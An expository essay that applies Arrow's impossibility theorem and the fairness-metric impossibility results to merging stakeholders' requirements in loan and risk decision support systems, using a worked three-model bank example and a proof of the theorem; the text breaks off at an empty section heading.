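# Arrow's theorem and the merging of stakeholders' fairness and explanation requirements in decision support systems

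## The proposal for one output that every stakeholder accepts

A decision support system is software that recommends decisions to the person or organisation responsible for making them. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many rely on machine learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, often in ways that even their engineers cannot fully trace. People therefore ask for the recommendations to be fair and for somebody to explain them. Every system has several stakeholders, the people or groups who use it, are affected by its decisions or oversee it, and what counts as fair or as an explanation depends on who is asking. Combining their views is a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective preference. Its best-known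 result, Arrow's theorem, limits what any procedure for combining rankings can achieve when there are three or more options.

Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, brought the problem to decision support systems. The two researchers, who work at the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, sort stakeholders into four groups: experts inside the organisation, direct recipients of its decisions, indirect recipients, and regulators. (Their conclusion counts five, presumably because the experts come in two sorts.)

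### What each group wants

IT experts manage the data and train the models. Statistical output is enough of an explanation for them, and they may consider a decision fair if it is accurate, meaning that it agrees with the historical record. Domain experts, such as loan officers and doctors, need reasons in ordinary language, presented in a form suited to their responsibilities. Some pass their work to another department, whose staff must be able to follow it, and others answer directly to a customer. A loan officer may consider a recommendation fair when it matches her experience, for instance that employees of large companies usually get their loans.

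Some of this rests on workshops that Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank, reported in *Towards Responsible AI*. The officers repeatedly raised affordability and whether two applicants in the same position would get the same answer. The data scientists preferred measures that compare whole groups, and one of them asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" But the two professions differed less than the later framework suggests. The officers also worried about young and foreign applicants as groups, both professions thought it unfair to use gender or citizenship, and Nakao and colleagues concluded that their needs were surprisingly similar. The workshops also involved only twelve employees of one bank, which is weak evidence about the professions in general.

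Direct recipients are the people about whom the organisation decides: applicants, patients, defendants, job candidates. Sometimes they want what the expert wants, as when patient and doctor both hope for an accurate diagnosis. In court the interests part. A judge wants the most accurate forecast of reoffending, while a defendant fears a false alarm above all. For him the number to push down is the false-positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the system flags anyway. (Nakao and Yokota write "maximize" at this point, evidently a slip.)

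A decision affects indirect recipients through their ties to someone else. An insurer that pays for treatment wants few false positives, while a recruitment agency that lives on commissions wants few suitable candidates rejected (false negatives) and so sides with the candidate. Public bodies may owe these recipients an explanation of their decisions, whereas a private bank might claim trade secrecy. Nakao and Yokota are less definite about which explanations recipients need. The right one depends on the recipient's interests and, for an organisation with branches around the world, on culture. For example, refusing a loan because of a relative's arrest record might seem unfair in one country and acceptable in another.

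Regulators want enough information to audit whether decisions are lawful, and they want the process and its results to be free of discriminatory bias. The framework uses "regulator" broadly, to include the investigative newsroom ProPublica as well as the European Commission. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act, whose duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, specifies how to measure bias. That choice falls to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, whoever interprets discrimination law. EU law is firmer about explanations. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that people have a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that a system actually applied, sufficient for them to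 contest the decision.

### The aim and the missing rule

Nakao and Yokota hold that a social decision should ideally be one that all stakeholders consider fair, and they want designers to integrate the different values into "outputs that all stakeholders agree upon". Most of what they say about how to reach such outputs is about collecting preferences. Workshops can hold only a few people, so Nakao and Yokota turn to crowdsourcing platforms, where they can question far more. They do not name a rule for turning the collected preferences into the agreed output, and they leave that step to future work.

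In a companion paper, *Toward Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair and Explainable Decision Makings*, Yokota and Nakao (2023) go slightly further. They explore a system that uses a questionnaire to turn stakeholders' values into numbers, then explains who gains and who loses from the integrated output. This complicates the aim of an output that everyone accepts, because stakeholders who lose cannot be agreeing that the output is their favourite. Their agreement might mean that they can live with the output, or that they accept the procedure even though they dislike the result, and a system would have to do quite different things to secure each. Yokota and Nakao (2025) are more guarded in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, a survey of 837 people. They call it difficult to aggregate stakeholders' views fairly and warn that averaging can marginalise minorities.

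### Three things an output can be

"Output" is also ambiguous. It can mean the model that an organisation adopts (or the standard it uses to choose one), the decision in a single case, or the explanation that accompanies that decision.

Arguments about the choice of model usually turn on fairness metrics. A fairness metric is a number that measures how equally a model treats groups or similar individuals. The simplest compares approval rates. Demographic parity holds when

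Pr(approved | group 1) = Pr(approved | group 2),

and the metric is the gap between the two sides, or their ratio. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed an alternative that they call equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

Pr(approved | group 1, would repay) = Pr(approved | group 2, would repay).

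Metrics of individual fairness include consistency, which checks whether similar applicants get similar results, and counterfactual fairness, which checks whether an applicant's result would stay the same if her gender or age were different. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 proposed fairness metrics. Each metric also needs a threshold, since exact equality is rare. Common conventions are to accept a ratio of approval rates of at least 80% or a gap of at most ten percentage points.

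Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, tested whether people who disagree about metrics can agree on one. They recruited 18 potential borrowers with no background in AI, and each ranked a top three from eight metrics for a credit-rating model. The researchers then formed three teams, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team for a result that every member approved. The first team narrowed the choice to two metrics by voting, then split three to three. In the second, everyone argued for their own list and no one changed position, and a vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. The third held a debate, which two members dominated.

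All three teams reached agreement by adopting a combination of metrics that had not been on the original list. One part was a group metric, conditional statistical parity, which asks for equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in legitimate respects such as employment or savings. The other was individual fairness, in the form of counterfactual fairness, to which the second team added consistency. The first two teams gave priority to the group metric and kept the individual one in reserve, for instance for complaints. The third reversed the order. The teams, which included no bankers or regulators, agreed on a set of standards but not on a model. Their agreement does not show that one model can meet all the standards, and Luo and colleagues note that conflicts may arise when developers optimise particular metrics.

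Merging can also happen without any negotiation. In the first of two experiments in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), 58 lay people marked a model's loan decisions as fair or unfair. The researchers then retrained one global model on everybody's feedback and, separately, a personal model for each participant. The global model merged the participants' judgments by a rule that nobody had chosen for that purpose. Participants could mark as many applications as they liked, so those who marked more supplied more of the new training data. Their feedback also differed in its effects. In one version of the personal models, the feedback of about a quarter of participants widened the disparity in approval rates between men and women. Personal models avoid merging, but a bank still has to give each applicant one answer.

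That answer is the second kind of output, and fairness metrics fit it badly. A metric such as demographic parity describes a batch of decisions, so it can't be calculated for a single approval. A regulator's demand for equal rates therefore doesn't determine how any one application should be decided, while the applicant may care about little besides the decision on her own. A single case also usually has only two options, approve or refuse, whereas a choice among models has many. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *Subjective fairness in algorithmic decision-support*, separate the fairness of the process, of the recommendation and of the final decision, and ask for whom each is fair. A loan to a poor applicant who may be unable to repay can be an act of social justice towards her but unfair to the bank's investors. They add that there is little difference in practice between recommending and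 deciding, because the people in charge often lack the capacity to examine each recommendation and simply accept it.

The third kind of output is the explanation. Many systems produce one by feature attribution, which gives each model input a number for its influence on the result. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's chance of repaying at 70% and a particular applicant's at 55%. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, splits the 15-point difference among the inputs, perhaps as −12 for her income, −8 for her short credit history and +5 for her savings. These numbers describe the model's arithmetic and do not show that a higher income would cause her to repay.

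Few people outside a data science team want to read such a list, and its readers bring different questions to it. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for interpreting explanation methods, a developer may be checking the data or the model's structure, an expert may ask whether the prediction fits what is known in the field, and an affected person may ask why this happened and what could change it.

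Here, unusually, one output can take several forms. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds a medical prediction and its SHAP values fixed while language models write separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Another language model checks each text against the fixed values. In one stroke case, it sent back a patient's text that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score. In tests against 11 alternatives, the system's texts did best for clinicians and patients, while simpler prompts did better for data scientists. Stakeholders who want different explanations can thus often each have their own, but these explanations all rely on the same attributions, and somebody still has to choose the method that produces those.

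### Three models for one bank

The rest of the discussion uses a constructed example in which a bank must choose one of three models for personal loans. Its applicants fall into two groups of 100. In group 1, 60 people would repay and 40 would default; in group 2, 40 would repay and 60 would default. Model A is the most accurate. Model P approves both groups at the same rate. Model T satisfies equal opportunity, which means it approves the same share of those who would repay in each group. All three can start from the same credit scores, because Hardt and colleagues showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity without retraining by setting a separate cut-off for each group on an existing score.

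| | Model A | Model P | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 1 | 62 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Approved in group 2 | 32 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Approved among group 1's repayers | 54 of 60 (90%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Approved among group 2's repayers | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 170 of 200 (85%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |

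Each model has advantages and drawbacks. Under A, a person in group 2 who would repay has a much lower chance of getting a loan than her counterpart in group 1. P removes the gap in approvals, but it illustrates an objection that Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity, that the quality of selection can differ between groups even when approval rates are equal. Of the 48 loans in each group, 3 go bad in group 1 and 14 in group 2. They also object that demographic parity would rule out even a flawless model, which here would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. T avoids both objections but is hard to check, because a bank can calculate approval rates from its records but never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

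Three stakeholders judge the models: a loan officer, an association that represents applicants, and a regulator. The table does not determine how any of them will rank A, P and T. The officer may weigh accuracy against the ease of explaining a refusal to a customer, the association may consider the total number of loans as well as their distribution, and the regulator may have doubts about separate cut-offs for separate groups. To merge their rankings, the bank needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns every admissible combination of rankings into one collective result. There are many such rules. Which conditions can one satisfy?

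## Fairness requirements that cannot all be met at once

The bank would not need an aggregation rule if the loan officer, the association and the regulator each named a fairness requirement and one model satisfied all three. Two results from 2016 and 2017 limit when such a model can exist, regardless of anyone's preferences.

Two fairness standards conflict in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since about equal shares of the black and white defendants who received one reoffended. These findings are compatible, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate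 impact*, showed how they are connected. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With such a difference, a program of realistic accuracy cannot satisfy both standards.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness requirements to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found the definitions incompatible.

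### Chouldechova's identity

The argument uses four quantities for each group. In lending, let "positive" mean "predicted to repay", and assume that the bank approves exactly the applicants with positive predictions.

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who would repay.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank approves.
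- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves.

Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires the same positive predictive value in both groups. ProPublica's standard, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, requires the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups.

In a group of N applicants, the bank approves TPR × p × N people who will repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who will default. The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Therefore

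FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the only thing on the right that can still differ is p. Suppose that 80% of one group would repay and 60% of another, and that PPV and TPR are 0.9 in both. The false-positive rates are then

0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40 and 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.15.

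Counting people gives the same result. Out of 100 applicants in the first group, the bank approves 72 of the 80 repayers and 8 of the 20 defaulters. Out of 100 in the second group, it approves 54 of the 60 repayers and 6 of the 40 defaulters. In both groups, one in ten approved applicants defaults, but a defaulter has a 40% chance of approval in the first group and a 15% chance in the second.

The three models from the constructed example show the same pattern, with base rates of 60% and 40%:

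| | Model A | Model P | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers among those approved, group 1 (PPV) | 54 of 62 (87%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |
| Repayers among those approved, group 2 (PPV) | 28 of 32 (88%) | 34 of 48 (71%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Approved among group 1's defaulters (FPR) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 of 40 (8%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Approved among group 2's defaulters (FPR) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

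Model A resembles COMPAS. It comes within half a point of predictive parity, but its error rates differ widely between groups. T equalises the true-positive rates but loses predictive parity.

The requirements can all be met in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the identity gives both groups the same FPR, and if prediction is perfect, every FPR is zero. For yes-or-no decisions, the second case also includes imperfect predictions under which no approved applicant ever defaults, however many good applicants the bank turns away, but few lenders could stay in business if they had to meet this condition.

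### The same conflict in scores

Many systems report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result about three conditions on such scores. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that repayers get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for defaulters.

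The proof is short. Call the average score of defaulters x and that of repayers y. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p.

With base rates of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives two equations, x = 4(1 − y) and x = 1.5(1 − y). Both hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero. With equal base rates, the two equations become one, which has many solutions. So the exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on where the scores come from, so a committee would face the same constraint as the bank's software.

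### Which requirements fit together

In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common fairness metrics for yes-or-no decisions. They found that any two can hold exactly at once, even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Some sets of three can also hold together, but no set of four can.

This is consistent with a theorem in Smola and Smola's paper, although the two seem to clash. The paper sorts the classic requirements into three families: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score in each group. When base rates differ, a useful score cannot satisfy two of these families unless it is perfect. Defrance and De Bie instead count single equations, and a family can contain several. Equal treatment of people with the same outcome, for instance, requires both equal TPR and equal FPR. Demographic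 parity can hold with either one, but not with both unless the decisions carry no information about who will repay.

Even when two fairness requirements are compatible, meeting both can make decisions less accurate. To satisfy demographic parity as well as equal opportunity, the bank could start from T and approve ten more people in group 2. All ten would have to be future defaulters, because approving any more repayers would violate equal opportunity. The share of correct decisions would fall from 83% to 78%.

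A longer list of requirements would not settle the matter either. Smola and Smola show that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares the groups in one respect, so if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another. This holds even with equal base rates. The result's practical importance is limited, because the failed criterion may be a mathematical function that no applicant or regulator would care about. Still, a stakeholder who joins late and looks for a violated criterion will find one.

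### Coming close to several requirements

Most stakeholders ask for less than exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But the usual conventions tolerate gaps of several points, so "nearly" can include a wide range of cases.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, measured how much. For three requirements (accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate, each equal across groups to within a tolerance g) they derived the share of all combinations of the two error rates that remains open when base rates differ by d:

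share = 4g/d − 4g²/d².

The bank's groups are 20 points apart. A tolerance of one point leaves 19% of the combinations open, and five points leaves 75%. Bell and colleagues found no such formula with PPV in place of accuracy, so they had a solver count the solutions in steps of one percentage point. It found 3,640 with no tolerance, all of them at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. These solutions, which they call "models", are combinations of rates, and a bank's data may not allow it to train a model with those rates.

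Their experiments used five real datasets and 32 pairings of an outcome with a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimiser had to select a given share of the people while keeping PPV and both error rates in each group between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. It succeeded at every selection size in 15 pairings, at some sizes in 14, and at none in the other three. One of those three grouped customers of a Taiwanese lender by education, with default rates between 11% and 25%. When the same customers were grouped by sex, with default rates of 21% and 24%, the optimiser succeeded at every size.

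The weakness of this test is that the optimiser used everyone's true outcome, which a bank doesn't have when it decides on a loan. The test proved that fair selections exist but did not show that a bank could find one in time, and Bell and colleagues leave the search for such models to later work. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) makes this criticism and tests a method that can be used without knowing those outcomes. The method takes a trained model, gives each group its own cut-offs and changes some decisions at random until the rates match. The target was a gap of at most five points in each of four metrics: approval rate, TPR, FPR and PPV. PPV gaps averaged seven points, and the other gaps were within the limit. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on a dataset of American incomes with five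 groups. An optimiser that was given the true outcomes for the test data reached only 62% and 69%, so a better adjustment of the same models would recover little of the lost accuracy.

The adjustment also widened an unconstrained gap, which in lending terms is the difference between groups in the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. It grew from 3 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 on the income data. When Jiang and Dobriban constrained this share together with TPR and PPV, there was often no solution within a five-point tolerance. With a ten-point tolerance, accuracy on the income data fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in approval rates doubled to 48 points. A bank that used the method would also have to tell some applicants that chance had decided their case, which would be a poor explanation.

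Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why closing one gap tends to open another. For any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group 1's share of repayers − group 1's share of defaulters).

Imbalance is the sum of the differences in score between the groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the sum of the differences in outcome between the groups among people with the same score. Both sums give more weight to outcomes or scores that many people from both groups share. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". In the constructed example, group 1 supplies 60% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters, so the bracket is 0.2 whichever model the bank picks, and only the error can change. If each decision counts as a score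 equal to the repayment rate of everyone who received it, the budget is 0.025 for A, 0.028 for T and 0.031 for P.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be small even when two gaps are large. The identity also leaves out demographic parity, and the totals do not reflect the gap that P closes. But the identity does explain why more accurate models in Bell and colleagues' results can more easily satisfy several metrics at once. In tests on COMPAS, Elzayn and Goldin found that standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to enlarge the total. The conflict is less strict when the outcome is a quantity, such as the fraction of a loan that someone pays back. For this kind of outcome, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced although the groups differ.

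So far the repayment rates have been treated as fixed for each group. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let people change their behaviour in response to the rewards or penalties attached to decisions. In their mathematical model, an institution first equalises the error rates and then adjusts these rewards or penalties until both groups comply at the same rate. Because the base rates are then equal, predictive parity and error rate balance both hold. However, the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. A bank, for example, could end up setting separate late fees or interest rates for each group, and an association of applicants would probably object to that at least as strongly as to unequal error rates.

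### Requirements and rankings

These results and Arrow's theorem are both impossibility theorems, but they concern different problems. A single official who wanted both predictive parity and equal error rates would face a conflict between these metrics even if nobody disagreed with her. Arrow's theorem concerns several people who rank the same options, and it limits the rules for combining their rankings, whatever the options are. Better predictions or wider tolerances can ease a conflict between metrics, but they don't help with Arrow's theorem, where the designer has to give up one of the conditions on the rule.

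The bank's problem depends on what it asks its stakeholders for. Suppose it asks for strict requirements. The officer wants repayment rates among approved applicants to be within 5 points of each other, the association wants approval rates within 10 points, and the regulator wants true-positive rates within 5. A passes only the officer's test, and P passes only the association's. T passes both of the other tests but fails the officer's, because its repayment rates are 92% and 76%. No model is acceptable to everyone, so a vote could only decide whose requirement to override. If the officer accepted a gap of 20 points, T would be the only model to pass all three tests, and the bank would not need a vote. If she accepted 25 points and the regulator accepted 10, P would also pass, and the bank would have to choose between T and P.

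If the bank instead asks stakeholders for rankings, it always has something to choose from, because a stakeholder can rank three models even when all of them are bad. But the rankings don't show that the models are bad. A regulator who ranks T first may still think T is unlawful. Some people want something between requirements and rankings, like the teams in Luo and colleagues' study who gave one standard priority and treated another as secondary, so that a model could fall short on the secondary standard and still be considered.

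A sensible questionnaire would therefore ask each stakeholder which models are unacceptable and, separately, how they rank the rest. Stakeholders might between them reject every model, and the bank would then need new models or weaker requirements before it could use a rule for combining the rankings. Arrow's theorem is relevant only if at least three models remain.

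## Arrow's theorem and why it holds

Suppose the loan officer, the regulator and the applicants' association find all three models acceptable, and the bank asks each for a ranking. The officer ranks them by accuracy, in the order A, T, P. The regulator compares the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay. The gap is zero for T, ten points for P and twenty for A, so the regulator ranks them T, P, A. The association ranks them P, A, T. It puts P first because P has the same approval rate for both groups and approves the most loans (96, against 94 for each of the others). It prefers A to T because A approves 82 of the 100 applicants who would repay and T approves 80.

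| | Officer | Regulator | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | T | P |
| Second | T | P | A |
| Third | P | A | T |

### The majority cycle

An obvious rule is to compare the models two at a time and side with the majority. The officer and the association prefer A to T, the officer and the regulator prefer T to P, and the regulator and the association prefer P to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't rank the models. Whichever model the bank adopts, two of the three stakeholders prefer the same alternative to it.

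The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes has a lot of power, because the model that enters last always wins. If the bank first puts A against T and then the winner against P, the result is P. If it starts with T against P, the result is A, and if it starts with P against A, the result is T.

Cycles are rare in small groups with few options. Three people can rank three models without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. The risk grows with the number of voters and options. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, put it at about one half for 25 voters and 11 candidates. Such figures assume that all rankings are equally likely, which they rightly call questionable.

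### Five conditions

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. The conditions below follow the modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

The notation x ≥ᵢ y means that stakeholder i ranks x at least as high as y, and x >ᵢ y means that i strictly prefers x to y. A profile is a list (≥₁, …, ≥ₙ) with one ranking for each stakeholder. The aggregation rule turns each profile into a collective comparison, written ≥ and > without a subscript.

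- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every list of n rankings, ties allowed. There are 13 ways to rank three models if ties count, so the bank's rule has to cover 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow's reason was that people choose a rule before they know what the preferences will be.
- Collective ordering: the result is complete (x ≥ y or y ≥ x, for any x and y) and transitive (if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z). If the bank's result has A above T and T above P, it must have A above P. Arrow later defended this condition on the ground that a choice should not depend on the path that leads to it, as it does when the last model to enter wins.
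- Unanimity: if x >ᵢ y for every i, then x > y. If all three stakeholders prefer T to P, so does the result.
- Independence: if every stakeholder orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the results for those profiles also order x and y the same way. A stakeholder who changes her mind only about where P belongs cannot thereby affect the collective order of A and T.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no stakeholder i such that, for every profile and every x and y, x >ᵢ y implies x > y. The bank may not simply copy the officer's ranking.

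Majority voting satisfies all of these except collective ordering. A natural repair is to keep it and declare a three-way tie whenever a cycle appears. To see why this fails, suppose that the regulator and the association both change their minds about A and P, and about nothing else:

| | Officer | Regulator | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | T | A |
| Second | T | A | P |
| Third | P | P | T |

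Nobody has changed the order of A and T or of T and P, so by independence each pair still ties. By collective ordering, A and P must then tie too. But all three stakeholders now prefer A to P, so a tie violates unanimity. The three-way tie on the original profile, though sensible in itself, therefore leads to a contradiction on the new one.

### The theorem

Arrow's theorem generalises this failure. If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of stakeholders (two or more), no aggregation rule satisfies unrestricted domain, collective ordering, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship together.

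With only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all five, so the theorem does not affect a rule for approving or refusing a single application. With three, any four of the conditions are compatible, and the bank could have a rule that violates only the fifth:

| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Collective ordering |
| The same vote, but only for profiles where it yields a ranking | Unrestricted domain |
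| Points for each place in a ranking (the Borda count) | Independence |
| Always A, T, P, whatever the stakeholders think | Unanimity |
| Always the officer's ranking | Non-dictatorship |

Arrow's theorem is closely connected to Condorcet's cycle. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved directly that any rule with the other four properties produces a cycle for some profile, and that for some profile the cycle runs through every alternative. A cycle through every alternative is worse than one among three options out of ten, which might leave a clear winner above those three.

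### The proof

The standard proof uses decisive groups of stakeholders. A group is decisive for x over y if the result ranks x strictly above y whenever all its members do, whatever anyone else prefers. It is almost decisive for x over y if the result ranks x strictly above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x and everyone outside the group strictly prefers y. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) attributes the stronger notion to Arrow and the weaker one to the economist Amartya Sen. The argument below, which follows Bouyssou and colleagues, assumes that a rule satisfies the first four conditions and shows that some stakeholder must be a dictator.

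It begins by showing that a group with power over one pair has power over all of them. Suppose the officer and the association are almost decisive for A over T. Take any profile in which they both prefer A to P, and let the regulator have any opinion at all about A and P. Now construct a second profile. The officer and the association rank the models A, T, P. The regulator puts T on top and orders A and P as before. By unrestricted domain, the rule must give a result for this profile, and that result has three features:

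- A is above T, because the officer and the association are almost decisive for A over T and the regulator disagrees with them.
- T is above P, by unanimity.
- A is therefore above P, by collective ordering.

Each stakeholder orders A and P the same way in both profiles, so by independence A is also above P in the original result. The regulator's opinion of A and P could have been anything, so the officer and the association are fully decisive for A over P.

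A similar construction shows that the officer and the association are decisive for P over T. They rank the models P, A, T, while the regulator puts A last and orders P and T either way. P is above A by unanimity, and A is above T because the two are almost decisive for that pair, so P is above T.

In general, a group that is almost decisive for x over y is decisive for x over z and for z over y, where z is any third alternative. Repeating these two steps shows that the group is decisive for every pair, including A over T itself and T over A.

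The rest of the proof shrinks the decisive group. Suppose the officer and the association are together decisive, and the rankings are those that produced the majority cycle: A, T, P for the officer; P, A, T for the association; and T, P, A for the regulator. The officer and the association both prefer A to T, so A is above T in the result. The next step is to determine where P goes.

If the result puts P above T, it matches the association's preference and not that of the other two stakeholders. By independence, the same happens whenever the stakeholders divide this way over P and T. The association alone is then almost decisive for P over T and so, by the argument about pairs, decisive for every pair.

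If the collective ordering does not put P above T, then it puts T at least as high as P, because it is complete. Since A is above T, A is also above P. Only the officer prefers A to P, so by independence again she is almost decisive for A over P, and therefore decisive for every pair of options.

In either case, one of the two is decisive alone. The same reasoning applies to any decisive group with more than one member. Assigning one member the officer's ranking, the other members the association's, and everyone outside the group the regulator's shows that either that one member is decisive alone or the others are decisive without her. Unanimity makes the group of all stakeholders decisive, so one can start with that group and split it repeatedly. Each split leaves a smaller decisive group, and after finitely many splits that group has one member. That person's strict preferences always become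 the collective ones, which non-dictatorship forbids.

This last step requires a finite number of stakeholders, which any bank has. With infinitely many, the splitting may never get down to one person, and Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles* that there need not be a dictator.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) contains a variant, for rankings without ties, that helps explain why majority voting breaks down. It shows that under Arrow's conditions, the members shared by any two decisive groups must also form a decisive group. Under majority voting among three people, every pair is decisive. The regulator is the only member shared by the officer-regulator pair and the regulator-association pair, so the regulator would have to be decisive alone. By the same argument, so would the officer and the association, which is impossible when the three disagree.

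Bonifacio's own proof, also for rankings without ties, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a profile in which nobody has a dictator's control over the result. It then rearranges the stakeholders' rankings, without changing the collective one, until they all disagree with the result about the same pair. This violates unanimity, as the failed three-way tie did.

### Common misreadings

Arrow's theorem is about a rule that has to work for all profiles, and independence links what the rule does in one profile to what it does in others. The three stakeholders may still agree, and the bank may still find a reasonable result for the rankings it has. If the regulator had preferred A to P, with everything else unchanged, majority voting would have given A, T, P. A bank that ranks three models once, and already has the stakeholders' rankings, can choose any result that respects unanimity,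 but it cannot claim to have followed a rule that would satisfy all five conditions for every profile.

None of the five conditions requires giving everyone an equal say, so equal voting power is not the cause of the problem. If the regulator's vote counted double, A and T would tie in the original profile, while T would still beat P and P would still beat A, which is not a ranking either. If it counted triple, the regulator would outvote the other two together and would be a dictator. The conditions don't require equal treatment of the models either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, independence allows a rule to take account of features other than preferences. The theorem would still apply if, for example, the bank required a larger majority to put A above T because A carries more legal risk.

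Arrow's "dictator" is a person whose strict preferences always match the collective ones. The word has caused confusion because this match alone does not give the person any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions and copies whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win, so Zelig fits the definition of a dictator even though he only follows his neighbour.

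The example depends on a restricted set of profiles in which Zelig always has an ally. Under unrestricted domain, the dictator's preferences must prevail even when everyone else opposes them, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "dictator". Even then, the dictator may be unable to pressure anyone and may not know that the software always sides with her. Other people may also have some influence. Arrow expected that a dictator who was indifferent between two options would leave the choice to them, according to *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009).

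The dictator in Arrow's theorem is one person whose strict preferences prevail in every profile. A voter whose ranking matches the result in a single profile is common and harmless. After the regulator and the association changed their minds about A and P, for example, majority voting would give A, T, P, which is exactly the officer's ranking, but this would not make her a dictator. In *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, Uhlmann (2023) is right that the definition involves no coercion. But he takes the point too far when he treats the dictator as a voter who happens, perhaps by chance, to match the result, and concludes that the theorem does not rule out a fair way of voting with rankings.

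Finally, the theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. The officer may think T is almost as good as A, but her ranking does not show this. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Sen later extended the framework to numerical utilities, where the result depends on whether one person's utility can be compared with another's.

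### Changed minds and withdrawn options

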